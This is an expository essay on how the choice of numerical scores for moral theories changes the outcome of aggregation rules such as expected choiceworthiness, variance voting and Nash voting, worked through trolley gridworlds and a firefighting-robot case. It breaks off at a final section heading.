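# How the numerical encoding of moral theories shapes the result of combining them

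## How several moral theories are turned into numbers and combined

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what morality requires, not about the facts. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice may know every relevant fact and still not know whether she has to donate, because she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

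A designer who wants a machine to act under moral uncertainty usually writes down, as numbers, how good or bad each option is according to each moral theory, then applies a procedure that merges the numbers into one choice. Much of the literature concerns the procedure, but the designer also has considerable freedom in choosing the numbers. In some cases, choosing different numbers changes what the machine does even though the theories and the designer's confidence in them stay the same.

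Most worked examples use two families of theory, utilitarian and deontological. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness or well-being overall, so a utilitarian might lie to save a life. Deontological theories judge an act, roughly, by whether it obeys a set of rules, so a deontologist who accepts the rule "lying is wrong" might tell the truth even if someone dies as a result. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that many deontologists consider causing a harm worse than failing to prevent it, while utilitarians often treat the two as equally wrong.

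### Scores and credences

An option's *choiceworthiness* is the score a moral theory gives it. MacAskill and colleagues define it as the strength of the reasons for choosing the option, and a higher score is better according to that theory. An *encoding* is the set of numbers a designer assigns to options or events to represent what a theory implies about them. The designer also gives each theory a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and the credences of all the theories considered sum to 1. An *aggregation rule* takes the scores and credences and returns one choice.

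On the standard view, only the ranking of options and the ratios of differences between their scores belong to a moral theory, while the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Suppose a theory ranks all options, including gambles, and the ranking meets the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (a set of consistency conditions on preferences). Then some set of numbers represents the ranking, and so does any *affine change* of those numbers, which multiplies them all by one positive number and adds a constant. For example, doubling the scores 0, 1 and 10 and adding 5 gives 5, 7 and 25, which carry the same information. In both sets, the step from the worst option to the middle one is a ninth of the step from the middle to the best.

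*Re-encoding* a theory means replacing one encoding with another that also fits what the theory implies. An affine change is the mildest form of re-encoding. Other forms alter the ratios. If a theory holds only that pushing a man to his death is much worse than diverting a danger towards him, the two acts can be assigned −4 and −1, or −40 and −1.

(Some theories offer a bare ranking and no distances at all. MacAskill and colleagues handle those with the Borda rule, a voting method that scores an option by how many others rank below it and above it. Everything that follows concerns theories with proper scores.)

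### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

The simplest aggregation rule is to *maximize expected choiceworthiness*, or MEC. Write Cᵢ for the credence in theory i and Wᵢ(a) for the score that theory i gives to option a. MEC picks the option with the largest value of

Σᵢ Cᵢ · Wᵢ(a)

MEC copies the way decision theorists treat ordinary risk, where one weighs each outcome by its probability. Its advantage over following the most likely theory appears when much more is at stake on one theory than on another. Suppose an agent has 51% credence in a theory on which option A is fine and option B is slightly wrong, and 49% credence in a theory on which A is gravely wrong and B is fine. Choosing A because of a difference of two percentage points seems reckless to MacAskill and colleagues, and MEC can lead the agent to choose B instead.

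But MEC only makes sense if the scores of different theories share a unit. Ecoffet and Lehman give the example of one theory scored in "utils" and another in "micro-utils". The second theory's numbers are a million times larger for no moral reason, so they dominate the sum.

If two theories are put on a common scale using a case on which they agree, the exchange rate between them can depend on which case is chosen. MacAskill and colleagues show this with utilitarianism and prioritarianism, a theory that gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. On both theories, saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving one might serve as the common unit. Suppose that utilitarianism counts years of life, prioritarianism counts the square root of years, and a drug would give two people aged 16 nine more years each. Saving one of them is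 worth 25 − 16 = 9 on utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 on prioritarianism, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian ones. If both people are 64 instead, the utilitarian value is still 9, but the prioritarian value is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian ones (their book rounds 0.54 to 0.5 and gets 18).

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, show that the choice of where to align two theories' scales can largely determine the result of combining them. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average well-being and total utilitarianism by the sum. If a designer scales the two theories to agree about worlds with one inhabitant, then in a world of billions the stakes are vastly larger under the total view, and it determines almost every decision that affects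 population size, even with a low credence. If the designer scales them to agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, the average view determines almost all of those decisions instead.

### Normalization and variance voting

The proposed remedy, *normalization*, rescales each theory's scores before they are added, so that no theory gains weight merely from having large numbers. Ideally, a theory's influence should be proportional only to its credence. MacAskill and colleagues call this ideal "equal say", and Ecoffet and Lehman call their version "Proportional Say".

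One way to rescale theories, proposed by the philosopher Ted Lockhart, is to treat every theory's best option as equally good and every theory's worst option as equally bad. MacAskill and colleagues object with the case of Sophie, who has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% in an absolutist theory on which nothing is more wrong than lying. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. If the best and worst are chosen from all possible options, Lockhart's method makes the lie as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. Sophie must then tell the truth, and would have to even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

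*Variance voting*, the method MacAskill and colleagues prefer, equalizes the spread of the scores instead of the extremes. For k options, compute each theory's mean score μᵢ and its variance

σᵢ² = (1/k) Σₐ (Wᵢ(a) − μᵢ)²

and then choose the option with the largest value of

Σᵢ Cᵢ · (Wᵢ(a) − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. A theory that gives all options the same score has σᵢ = 0 and drops out.

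An example from *Moral Uncertainty* shows the difference between the two rules. It has three options and two theories, and each theory has a credence of 0.5. The last two columns come from the formulas above.

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | MEC | Variance voting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | −0.30 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 49.5 | 0.59 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | −0.30 |

MEC picks C, the worst option by Theory 1. Variance voting picks B, which both theories rate as nearly the best. Theory 1's scores have a mean of 6.33 and a standard deviation of 4.50, so B's rescaled score is (9 − 6.33)/4.50 = 0.59. Theory 2's scores have a mean of 63.3 and a standard deviation of 45.0, which also gives B 0.59. Theory 2 is Theory 1 with A and C swapped and every score multiplied by ten. Dividing Theory 2's scores by ten makes MEC pick B as well, with an expected score of 9, against 5 each for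 A and C.

One argument for using the variance rather than some other measure of spread is geometric. A theory's scores for k options can be treated as the coordinates of a point in k-dimensional space. Theories that give every option the same score lie on a diagonal line and have no influence on any choice, so MacAskill and colleagues measure a theory's influence by its distance from that line. For a fixed number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, so theories with equal variance have equal influence. The argument is not decisive. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors prefer the variance only tentatively, and they show that other assumptions they consider reasonable lead to other normalizations, including Lockhart's.

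### Learning agents and the two ways of taking the variance

So far, each option has been a single choice. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent acts many times and learns by trial and error. At each step it is in some *state*, takes an *action*, and receives a number called the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule that determines which action it takes in each state, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward.

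Ecoffet and Lehman replace the single reward with one choiceworthiness function per theory. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) finds setups with several ethical reward functions easier to interpret than those with one, since separate functions can stand for separate moral reasons for an action. MEC needs no new machinery here: the reward is the credence-weighted sum of the theories' scores. Variance voting needs a score for the long-run effects of an action. For each theory, Ecoffet and Lehman use

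Qᵢ(s, a) = the expected value of Σₜ γᵢᵗ · Wᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

The sum covers the scores from taking action a in state s and then following whatever compromise policy results. The *discount factor* γᵢ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each score once for every time step it lies in the future. Ecoffet and Lehman set it to 1 throughout, so later harms count in full.

When there are many decisions, the variance can be taken over the options in the decision at hand, which philosophers call the narrow version, or over the options in many decisions together, the broad version. MacAskill and Ord co-wrote two works that disagree about which to use. *Moral Uncertainty* prefers the narrow version, without much confidence, for two reasons. The narrow version offers a principled answer to "infectious incomparability", the problem that options which one theory cannot compare may leave the combined verdict undefined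 too. It is also easier to use, since an agent can know at least roughly what its current options are but can hardly survey every option it might ever face. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors prefer the broad version. Narrow normalization can recommend A over B, B over C, and C over A when the options are offered in pairs, and it can't account for the fact that a decision about a lie may be momentous for a Kantian and trivial for a utilitarian.

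Ecoffet and Lehman's algorithm uses broad normalization. It subtracts the mean within each state, but divides by the square root of a variance averaged over the states the agent visits under its own policy. If a theory's Q-values for two actions differ by 1 in one state and by 10 in another, and the agent visits both equally often, narrow normalization gives votes of +1 and −1 in both states. Averaging the variances gives a standard deviation of about 3.55 for both, so the votes are ±0.14 in the low-stakes state and ±1.41 in the high-stakes one.

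The hand calculations in the following sections use the narrow version, which requires only a table of scores. With just two options, this version gives every theory that isn't indifferent scores of +1 and −1, so the option preferred by the theory with more credence is chosen, whatever the original scores were. The sizes of the original scores matter only when there are three or more options.

### Nash voting

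Variance voting fixes each theory's votes by formula. In *Nash voting*, which Ecoffet and Lehman also propose, each theory has its own voting agent, and the voting agents act strategically. All of them start an episode with the same budget. At each step, voting agent i casts a positive or negative vote Vᵢ(s, a) on every available action, and the machine takes the action with the largest value of

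Σᵢ Cᵢ · Vᵢ(s, a)

In the main experiments, the algorithm subtracts the total absolute size of a voting agent's votes, Σₐ |Vᵢ(s, a)|, from that agent's budget. If the votes exceed the remaining budget, the algorithm shrinks them to fit, and the agent has no budget left for the rest of the episode. Each agent learns to vote in the way that maximizes its own theory's total choiceworthiness, given how the others vote. A stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own votes.

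The slides for Lehman and Ecoffet's *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* work through a single step. Theory 1 has a credence of 20%, and its agent votes +1 for doing nothing and −2 for switching, which uses 3 of its budget of 3.5. Theory 2 has a credence of 80%, and its agent votes −0.5 for doing nothing and +1 for switching, which uses 1.5 of its budget of 2.1. Weighted by credence, the votes total 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 for doing nothing and −0.4 + 0.8 = 0.4 for switching. The machine therefore switches, and the remaining budgets are 0.5 and 0.6.

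### The trolley gridworlds

The experiments use four small grids based on the trolley problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* credits to Philippa Foot (1967). In Foot's case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one other person. The facts are certain, so any remaining uncertainty is moral. In the grids, the trolley moves one tile per step towards X people, and the agent can walk to places where it can intervene.

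- In the *classic* grid, the agent can stand on a switch that sends the trolley into one bystander. Utilitarianism scores switching −1 and doing nothing −X, and deontology scores them −1 and 0. This grid tests whether the choice responds to the stakes, that is, to X.
- In the *double* grid, two people stand on the side track, and the agent has a further option: to push a large man into the trolley's path, which harms him and stops the trolley. Switching is a possible compromise here.
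- In the *guard* grid, a guard protects the large man, and the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push. Utilitarianism is indifferent to the lie. Deontology counts it as bad, though not nearly as bad as pushing. To lie and then not push is pointless on both theories, and a badly designed algorithm may do exactly that.
- In the *doomsday* grid, the agent faces the classic choice plus an action that harms a great many people, with a score of −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology. Neither theory ever favours it, so its presence ought not to affect the choice between the other two. Under variance voting it does.

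The double grid has the scores that later calculations use most:

| | Push the large man | Switch (hits 2 people) | Do nothing (hits X people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

The utilitarian row is a head count. The deontological row counts only harms the agent brings about, so harm to the X people doesn't affect the score. An encoding's *causal scope* is the set of harms it counts against the agent. Pushing scores worse than switching, in line with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to an end is worse than harming them as a side effect. The deontological row is not a head count, even of the people the agent harms, since switching scores −1 both here, where it hits two people, and in the classic grid, where it hits one.

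## The argument that encoding settles the verdict

The double grid's score table has six entries, and Ecoffet and Lehman filled them in before any aggregation rule ran. The argument that such entries settle what the machine does has five premises:

1. An aggregation rule works only on scores, credences and the list of options.
2. A moral theory, as philosophers state it, usually fits many encodings.
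3. Normalization cancels affine changes and nothing more.
4. The encodings that fit a theory differ by more than an affine change.
5. Differences of that kind can change which option wins.

### What a rule works on

Premise 1 is close to true by definition. The formulas for MEC and variance voting contain scores and credences, but not the reasons behind the scores. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik discuss Cake or Death, a toy problem published by Abel and colleagues in 2016. An agent doesn't know whether the ethical thing to do is to bake people a cake or to kill three of them. Baking brings a reward of 1 in one state, killing brings a reward of 3 in another, and the agent can ask a companion which state it is in. The policy with the highest expected reward is to ask first and then bake or kill accordingly. Knoks and Slavkovik object that, on this encoding,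 killing three people is the morally best act in the second state. A learning algorithm can't detect the problem because it receives only the reward of 3, not the reason for it.

In a learning agent, the rule has a few more inputs, such as how often the agent visits each state or how large the voting budget is, but none of them describes what a theory forbids or why.

A designer could try to give the rule something besides scores, such as a flag on every option that breaks a promise. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, studies a similar problem in welfare economics, where a planner wants to rank states of society by both people's welfare and facts that aren't about welfare. He shows that the planner can't combine the two unless levels of welfare can be compared between people, even if the ranking doesn't have to respect unanimous preferences. If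 only levels are comparable, the planner still can't give the different considerations independent weights. If this carries over to moral theories, the flag helps only a designer who can already compare levels of choiceworthiness across theories, and people dispute whether anyone can.

### What a theory leaves open

Deontological theories mostly give verdicts such as "required", "permissible" and "wrong". These don't come in degrees, as Knoks and Slavkovik point out, whereas "good" and "bad" do. A reward also comes in degrees, so it can't represent wrongness, but it can represent how good an act is in some respect or how strong a reason there is for or against it. An act instead counts as wrong if the best policy doesn't include it. A designer who turns "pushing is wrong" into −4 has added a degree that the verdict didn't contain, and which policy is best depends on such numbers.

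Philosophers have a procedure for turning a rule-based theory into a ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* illustrates it with a theory on which an act is right if it accords with God's will, and God wills that people keep the Ten Commandments. The procedure is to rank outcomes in which the agent breaks no commandment above outcomes in which the agent breaks one, and then require the agent never to bring about an outcome ranked below an available alternative. This produces a new theory with the same verdicts as the original.

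Many different sets of scores can reproduce the same verdicts. Suppose a theory implies only that pushing and switching are wrong in the double grid and that doing nothing is right. Any scores that rank doing nothing highest reproduce those verdicts. For push, switch and nothing, these include (−4, −1, 0), (−1, −1, 0) and (−1, −4, 0). Ecoffet and Lehman use the last set in one experiment, where they call it "altered deontology" and say it isn't meant as a valid ethical theory. The further judgment that pushing is worse than switching rules out that set.

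Some theories include a specific number, but the cases that motivate a theory may not determine what that number should be. "Schefflerian utilitarianism", in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article, forbids an act only if some alternative produces both more welfare for everyone except the agent and more total welfare when the agent's share is multiplied by ten. Suppose an agent needs two tablets to relieve a moderate pain, and two strangers in equal pain need one tablet each. The theory permits the agent to take both tablets or to give them away, which matches common opinion. The article concedes that the ten seems arbitrary. Any multiplier above two gives the same answer here, because the agent's relief then outweighs the relief of two strangers.

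One could reply that changing the ratios produces a different theory, since on the standard view the ratios of differences belong to the theory itself. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* takes this view. It assumes that a decision-maker has credence only in "complete" theories, each of which gives a choiceworthiness to every option in every possible situation. On that definition, premise 2 is false. But the paper concedes that the assumption is unrealistic, because people have credence in particular claims such as "eating meat is permissible". The score of an option given such a claim is then an average over all the complete theories on which the claim is true. A designer who enters one row of numbers for "deontology" has either chosen one of many complete deontological theories or estimated their average.

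### Rescaling, reshaping and re-scoping

Three kinds of re-encoding affect aggregation differently. *Rescaling* is an affine change to a theory's scores. *Reshaping* keeps the theory's ranking of the options but changes the ratios of differences between their scores. *Re-scoping* changes which events count towards the score, and therefore changes the ranking.

A case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how re-scoping works. Abe can stop Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. If every broken promise counts as −1, breaking his promise scores −1 and keeping it scores −2. If only Abe's own broken promises count, the scores are −1 and 0, which reverses the ranking. Only the second encoding fits commonsense morality, on which Abe should keep his promise, but both encodings fit a theory that implies only that broken promises are bad.

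Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences or welfare into one ranking, has a precise way to describe what a rule is immune to. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, treats conditions on aggregation as ways of making some kinds of information "inadmissible": if the result has to stay the same whenever a certain feature of the input changes, the rule can't use that feature. Christian List sets out the resulting classification in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Each type of scale permits certain transformations of the scores, and whatever a permitted transformation can alter is an artefact of the representation, like the difference between centimetres and inches. The definitions concern people's welfare, but they apply just as well with moral theories in place of people:

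- On an *ordinal* scale without comparisons, each theory's scores can undergo any transformation that preserves their order. This permits both rescaling and reshaping.
- On a *cardinal* scale without comparisons, each theory's scores can undergo an affine change of their own. This permits rescaling only.
- With *unit comparability*, each theory's scores can shift by a constant of their own, but the multiplier has to be the same for all theories.

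All of these scales preserve each theory's ranking, so none of them permits re-scoping. The table below shows which rules always return the same choice after a designer re-encodes one theory.

| Rule | Rescaling | Reshaping | Re-scoping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEC | Only if the multiplier is 1 | No | No |
| Lockhart's method | Yes | Only with two options | No |
| Variance voting | Yes | Only with two options | No |
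| Borda rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nash voting, two theories, one decision | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nash voting, several decisions | Yes | No | No |

In Nash voting, an agent that maximizes its theory's total score has the same best strategy if all the scores double. Ecoffet and Lehman found that in a single trolley problem, the theory with more credence gets its favourite option, however slightly it prefers that option. They then put two trolley problems into one episode and hid the stakes of the second. Voting agents learned to save their budget when the stakes of the first were low, so the relative sizes of the scores affected the outcome.

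Premise 3 takes a line of algebra for variance voting. If W becomes aW + b, with a positive, the mean becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation aσ, so that

(aW + b − (aμ + b)) / (aσ) = (W − μ) / σ

and the change disappears. Normalization is itself an affine change, so it leaves the ratios of differences as it found them. If two encodings have different ratios beforehand, they have different ratios afterwards. This is true of all six methods that Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors compare, Lockhart's included.

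(In a learning agent, the constant has to be added to the long-run value Qᵢ. A penalty of 1 on every time step lowers the value of an action by 10 if it leads to a ten-step episode, and by 2 if it leads to a two-step one. This is not an affine change of the values, and it can alter the choice.)

Some people dispute that a theory's unit is an artefact. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that can reach only one of two rooms. The right-hand room is burning and has a collapsed person in it. The left-hand room has four residents, with a 50% chance that they are at home. Utilitarianism scores going left −1 and going right −2, while deontology scores them −10,000 and −1,000. With a credence of only 1% in deontology, MEC gives −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right. Dividing both deontological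 scores by 100 changes the sums to −1.99 and −2.08, and the robot goes left.

Szabo and colleagues blame MEC for the robot's behaviour and propose other rules. They argue that a designer can't simply normalize such magnitudes away, because some prohibitions, such as the ban on torture in international law, really do carry extreme stakes. Yet they call the deontological scores a "numerical proxy" for the force of an obligation and don't say how to obtain them. If the magnitudes carry moral information, someone has to be able to measure it. Their objection also applies to only one use of normalization. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that a designer can accept that one theory's stakes are truly higher and still rescale it, to keep theories with very high stakes from having too much influence.

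MEC requires only unit comparability between theories, because adding a constant to one theory's scores raises every option's sum by the same amount. Szabo and colleagues write that it assumes a ratio scale shared by all theories, which is a stronger requirement because it includes a common zero point.

A rule that is immune to rescaling each theory separately has to violate one of the conditions in Arrow's impossibility theorem. The theorem concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one complete, consistent ranking. No such rule can follow unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options without regard to the others, and avoid giving one individual the final say in every case. Sen proved that replacing the rankings with cardinal scores doesn't help as long as the scores of different individuals aren't comparable. This is because, as Roberts explains,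 cardinal scores add only comparisons between differences. Those comparisons involve at least three options, but the condition on pairs allows only two to be considered. Variance voting violates the condition on pairs, which is why the doomsday action can affect the choice between two other options.

### Whether the fitting encodings differ in shape

Comparing how two encodings rank gambles can show whether they represent the same theory. Suppose deontology is encoded with pushing at −4, switching at −1 and doing nothing at 0. Then switching for certain is as bad as a gamble with a 25% chance of pushing and a 75% chance of doing nothing, since 0.25 × −4 = −1. If pushing is at −1.1 instead, the chance of pushing has to be about 91% for the gamble to be as bad as switching. A deontologist with a settled opinion about such gambles can accept at most one of these encodings. But neither the judgment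 that pushing is worse than switching nor a list of forbidden acts provides such an opinion.

Each of the two rows also has a natural reading. Ecoffet and Lehman chose (−4, −1, 0) in keeping with the doctrine of double effect. The row (−1.1, −1, 0) resembles what Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors call a "Bipolar" theory, such as a view on which violating rights is impermissible, everything else is permissible, and differences within each class are very small. Both readings are recognizably deontological, so premise 4 seems to hold for deontology.

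The argument is weaker for utilitarianism. If the designer counts the people harmed, the double grid with X = 5 determines the scores (−1, −2, −5). To score harm to the five at −2.1, the designer has to count something else, such as years of life lost. Suppose that the trolley kills whoever it hits, and that the large man has 40 years left, the two people on the side track have 80 between them, and the five have 84 between them. In units of 40 years, the scores are then (−1, −2, −2.1). This is still utilitarianism, with the same ranking, but the designer has less freedom than with deontology, because once a utilitarian has specified what welfare is, the facts determine the ratios between the scores.

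### Three verdicts from one dilemma

One example is enough to establish premise 5. It uses the double grid with five people on the main track, a credence of 0.5 in each theory, and variance voting. In the table below, the scores in brackets are the raw encodings for push, switch and nothing, and the other columns contain the normalized scores. Utilitarianism always ranks push first and nothing last, while deontology always ranks nothing first and push last.

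| Encoding | Push | Switch | Nothing | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarianism (−1, −2, −5) | 0.98 | 0.39 | −1.37 | |
| Deontology (−4, −1, 0) | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 | |
| *Weighted sum* | −0.20 | 0.39 | −0.20 | **Switch** |
| Utilitarianism (−1, −2, −5) | 0.98 | 0.39 | −1.37 | |
| Deontology (−1.1, −1, 0) | −0.81 | −0.60 | 1.41 | |
| *Weighted sum* | 0.09 | −0.11 | 0.02 | **Push** |
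| Utilitarianism (−1, −2, −2.1) | 1.41 | −0.60 | −0.81 | |
| Deontology (−4, −1, 0) | −1.37 | 0.39 | 0.98 | |
| *Weighted sum* | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.09 | **Nothing** |

Under the first encoding, the machine chooses to switch. If the designer lowers the deontological penalty for pushing from 4 to 1.1, the machine pushes. If the designer instead keeps the original penalty and changes the utilitarian score for doing nothing from −5 to −2.1, the machine does nothing. Every option therefore wins under some encoding.

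Most of the change in the second result comes from switching losing votes, though pushing also gains from its lower penalty. Both deontological encodings put a raw distance of 1 between switching and doing nothing. After normalization, this distance is 0.59 in the first encoding and 2.01 in the second, which more than triples the strength of deontology's vote against switching. Variance voting gives each theory a fixed amount of spread, so when the lower penalty nearly closes the gap between pushing and switching, the gap between switching and doing nothing widens.

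Other rules give similar results. MEC makes the same three choices, with winning sums of −1.5, −1.05 and −1.05. Lockhart's method also chooses switching on the first encoding, but on the other two it ranks switching last and ties pushing with doing nothing.

A designer who finds both deontological rows plausible could treat them as two theories and split deontology's 0.5 credence between them. With an even split and the utilitarian head count, the machine goes back to switching, which has a sum of 0.14, against −0.05 for pushing and −0.09 for doing nothing. But if the milder row gets more than about three quarters of deontology's share, the machine pushes, so the verdict still depends on the designer's discretion, now in setting the credences instead of the penalties.

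### What the rule still decides

The argument supports the modest claim that, in some dilemmas, two encodings that fit the same theories lead the same rule to different choices. The three verdicts prove this if the encodings do fit.

A stronger claim, that any reasonable rule returns the same option once the scores and credences are fixed, is false, although MEC and variance voting do agree on all three encodings above. On the first encoding, variance voting switches whenever the credence in utilitarianism is between 25% and 75%. Ecoffet and Lehman found that Nash voting in this grid instead pushes when utilitarianism has more credence and does nothing when deontology has more, apart from minor artefacts. The two rules therefore disagree across half the range of credences with the same scores. In the firefighting robot case, there are only two options, so variance voting follows the theory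 with 99% of the credence and sends the robot left, whereas MEC sends it right.

The way the rule is trained can also affect the result. In another experiment, Ecoffet and Lehman gave Nash voting's agents no information about which opponent they faced. During training, each agent was randomly set to pursue utilitarianism, deontology or the invented altered deontology. In the tests, utilitarianism faced deontology as before, and the machine now sometimes switched. Ecoffet and Lehman conclude that Nash voting fails to compromise partly because each agent can vote tactically against a known opponent.

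Sen's idea of inadmissible information suggests that the rule is better described as determining which features of an encoding can matter. MEC uses the unit and the ratios, variance voting discards the unit, and the Borda rule discards the ratios as well. A designer who adopts the Borda rule need not worry whether the badness of pushing is set at 4 or 1.1, but the three options then tie in the double grid with equal credences.

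Some verdicts stay the same under every re-encoding. Ecoffet and Lehman prove that variance voting respects unanimity. If every theory scores option A at least as high as option B, and a theory with some credence scores it higher, then A's weighted sum is larger and B can't win. So if all the theories prefer A to B on every encoding that fits them, no choice among those encodings will make B win. MEC respects unanimity for the same reason. Ecoffet and Lehman suspect that Nash voting does not, because strategic voters can reach an equilibrium that is worse for all of them, but they don't prove this.

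Credence also limits the effect of reshaping the scores. When a theory ranks three options without ties, the normalized distance between its best and worst options is between 2.12 and 2.45, wherever the middle option falls. In the double grid, doing nothing can therefore beat pushing under variance voting only if the credence in utilitarianism is below about 54%. At a credence of 60%, a designer can still reshape the scores to switch the machine's choice between pushing and switching, but cannot make it do nothing.

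## How large a penalty a forbidden act receives

A designer who represents a prohibition by a negative score chooses both the overall size of the theory's scores and the ratio between the penalties for different acts. The overall size matters under MEC but not under variance voting, while the ratio matters under both.

### A tenfold penalty in the classic grid

Ecoffet and Lehman tested the effect of the penalty's size in the classic grid, where switching harms one bystander and doing nothing harms X people, with X between 1 and 10. They compared deontology's usual score of −1 for switching with a "boosted" score of −10, and left the utilitarian count of people harmed unchanged. Under MEC, the two encodings led to very different choices.

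A short calculation shows why. Let c be the credence in utilitarianism and d the deontological penalty for switching. The credence-weighted sums are

switch: −c − (1 − c)d

do nothing: −cX

so MEC switches when c(X − 1) > (1 − c)d, which is the same as

c > d / (X − 1 + d)

The table gives this minimum credence in utilitarianism for both penalties.

| People on the main track | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 10 |
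| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

With equal credences, MEC switches when X is greater than d + 1. X must be more than two people with the original penalty and more than eleven with the boosted one, so with the boosted penalty MEC never switches at equal credences in the range that Ecoffet and Lehman tested.

In terms of odds, the condition is c/(1 − c) > d/(X − 1). Multiplying X − 1 by ten therefore has the same effect as multiplying the odds on deontology by ten. If a designer publishes the credences but not the penalty, outsiders can't tell how much influence deontology has over the machine.

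Under variance voting, Ecoffet and Lehman got the same result with both penalties, since the boost is an affine change. But this doesn't settle how many lives outweigh the wrong of switching. In the narrow version, the theory with the larger credence wins, while in the broad version the answer depends on which episodes the agent trains on.

Suppose that each episode consists of this one choice and that X is spread evenly between 1 and 10. The root-mean-square of X − 1, the amount at stake under utilitarianism, is √27, or about 5.2. The broad version then makes the same choices as MEC with d = 5.2, and with five people on the track it switches if c is above 0.57. If X were spread evenly between 1 and 100, the equivalent d would be about 57, and c would have to be above 0.93 for it to switch with five people on the track.

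### The firefighting robot

Szabo and colleagues' firefighting robot has the same problem on a larger scale. Its utilitarian scores are expected deaths. Its deontological score for going left is −10,000, because going left makes the collapsed person's death certain. The score for going right is −1,000, because the residents on the left might be at home and die. Szabo and colleagues based these values on those used in other works for similar cases.

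With two options, MEC's choice depends only on each theory's credence multiplied by the gap between its scores. Deontology has a credence of 0.01 and a gap of 9,000 in favour of going right, which gives 90. Utilitarianism has a credence of 0.99 and a gap of 1 in favour of going left, which gives 0.99. The two products would be equal if the deontological scores were divided by 90/0.99, or about 90.9. Dividing them by 91 is therefore enough to switch the choice from right to left, while dividing them by 90 is not.

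| Deontological scores divided by | Sum for left | Sum for right | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −100.99 | −11.98 | Right |
| 90 | −2.101 | −2.091 | Right |
| 91 | −2.089 | −2.090 | Left |

With the original scores, deontology determines what the robot does at any credence above 1 in 9,001. Szabo and colleagues prove that under MEC, an additional theory can determine the ranking by itself, however small its credence, if the differences between its scores are large enough. This holds for any theories and actions the agent starts with. They call a rule with this property "Pascalian" and propose trimmed means and medians as replacements for MEC.

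### Whether the size of a penalty means anything

Ecoffet and Lehman write that there is "no fact of the matter" about whether −1 or −10 is the more correct penalty. Both encodings represent the same preferences, and the theories measure different things. Utilitarianism counts the people harmed, while deontology measures something like how far the agent caused the harm. Szabo and colleagues disagree and object to normalizing such magnitudes away, but their proof can't support them on this point because it assumes that all theories share one scale.

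Their better argument comes from *threshold deontology*, which they say inspired the robot's scores. On this view, obligations are very strong but give way when enough is at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a theory that allows killing an innocent person only to save 1,000 or more people. A natural way to encode this theory is to make killing 1,000 times as bad as letting one person die. If a designer cuts the penalty for killing to 100 and leaves the other scores alone, the result is a different theory, which allows killing to save 100 people. The size of the penalty is therefore meaningful here, because the theory also gives a score to lives lost through inaction.

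To carry that meaning over to MEC, the designer has to add an assumption, such as that a life lost through inaction counts equally in threshold deontology and in utilitarianism. Many people would accept this assumption, but aligning two theories on a different case can give a different exchange rate, as the comparison with prioritarianism showed.

Ecoffet and Lehman's deontology has no threshold. It gives doing nothing a score of 0 however many people die, so −1 and −10 do represent the same theory, and Ecoffet and Lehman are right about their own example. The robot's deontology is a harder case because Szabo and colleagues describe a very strong obligation but never say how many lives would outweigh it. Their example gives no reason to prefer −10,000 as the score for the left room over −110 (roughly −10,000 divided by 91).

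Ecoffet and Lehman also consider that a common scale may exist but be difficult to find. Researchers could ask experts for scores directly, or ask them what to do under moral uncertainty in various situations and infer the scale. As an example of the second method, suppose someone has equal credence in the two theories and thinks the agent should switch only if more than six people are on the track. The threshold formula then gives d = 5. With the same penalty, someone with a credence of only 0.2 in utilitarianism should want the agent to switch only if more than 21 people are on the track. If people's answers don't fit this pattern, either MEC or the idea of a single d is a poor model of their judgment. The method assumes that people already know how to act under moral uncertainty in at least some cases, but a designer may be adopting an aggregation rule because they lack that knowledge.

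### The ratio that decides the compromise

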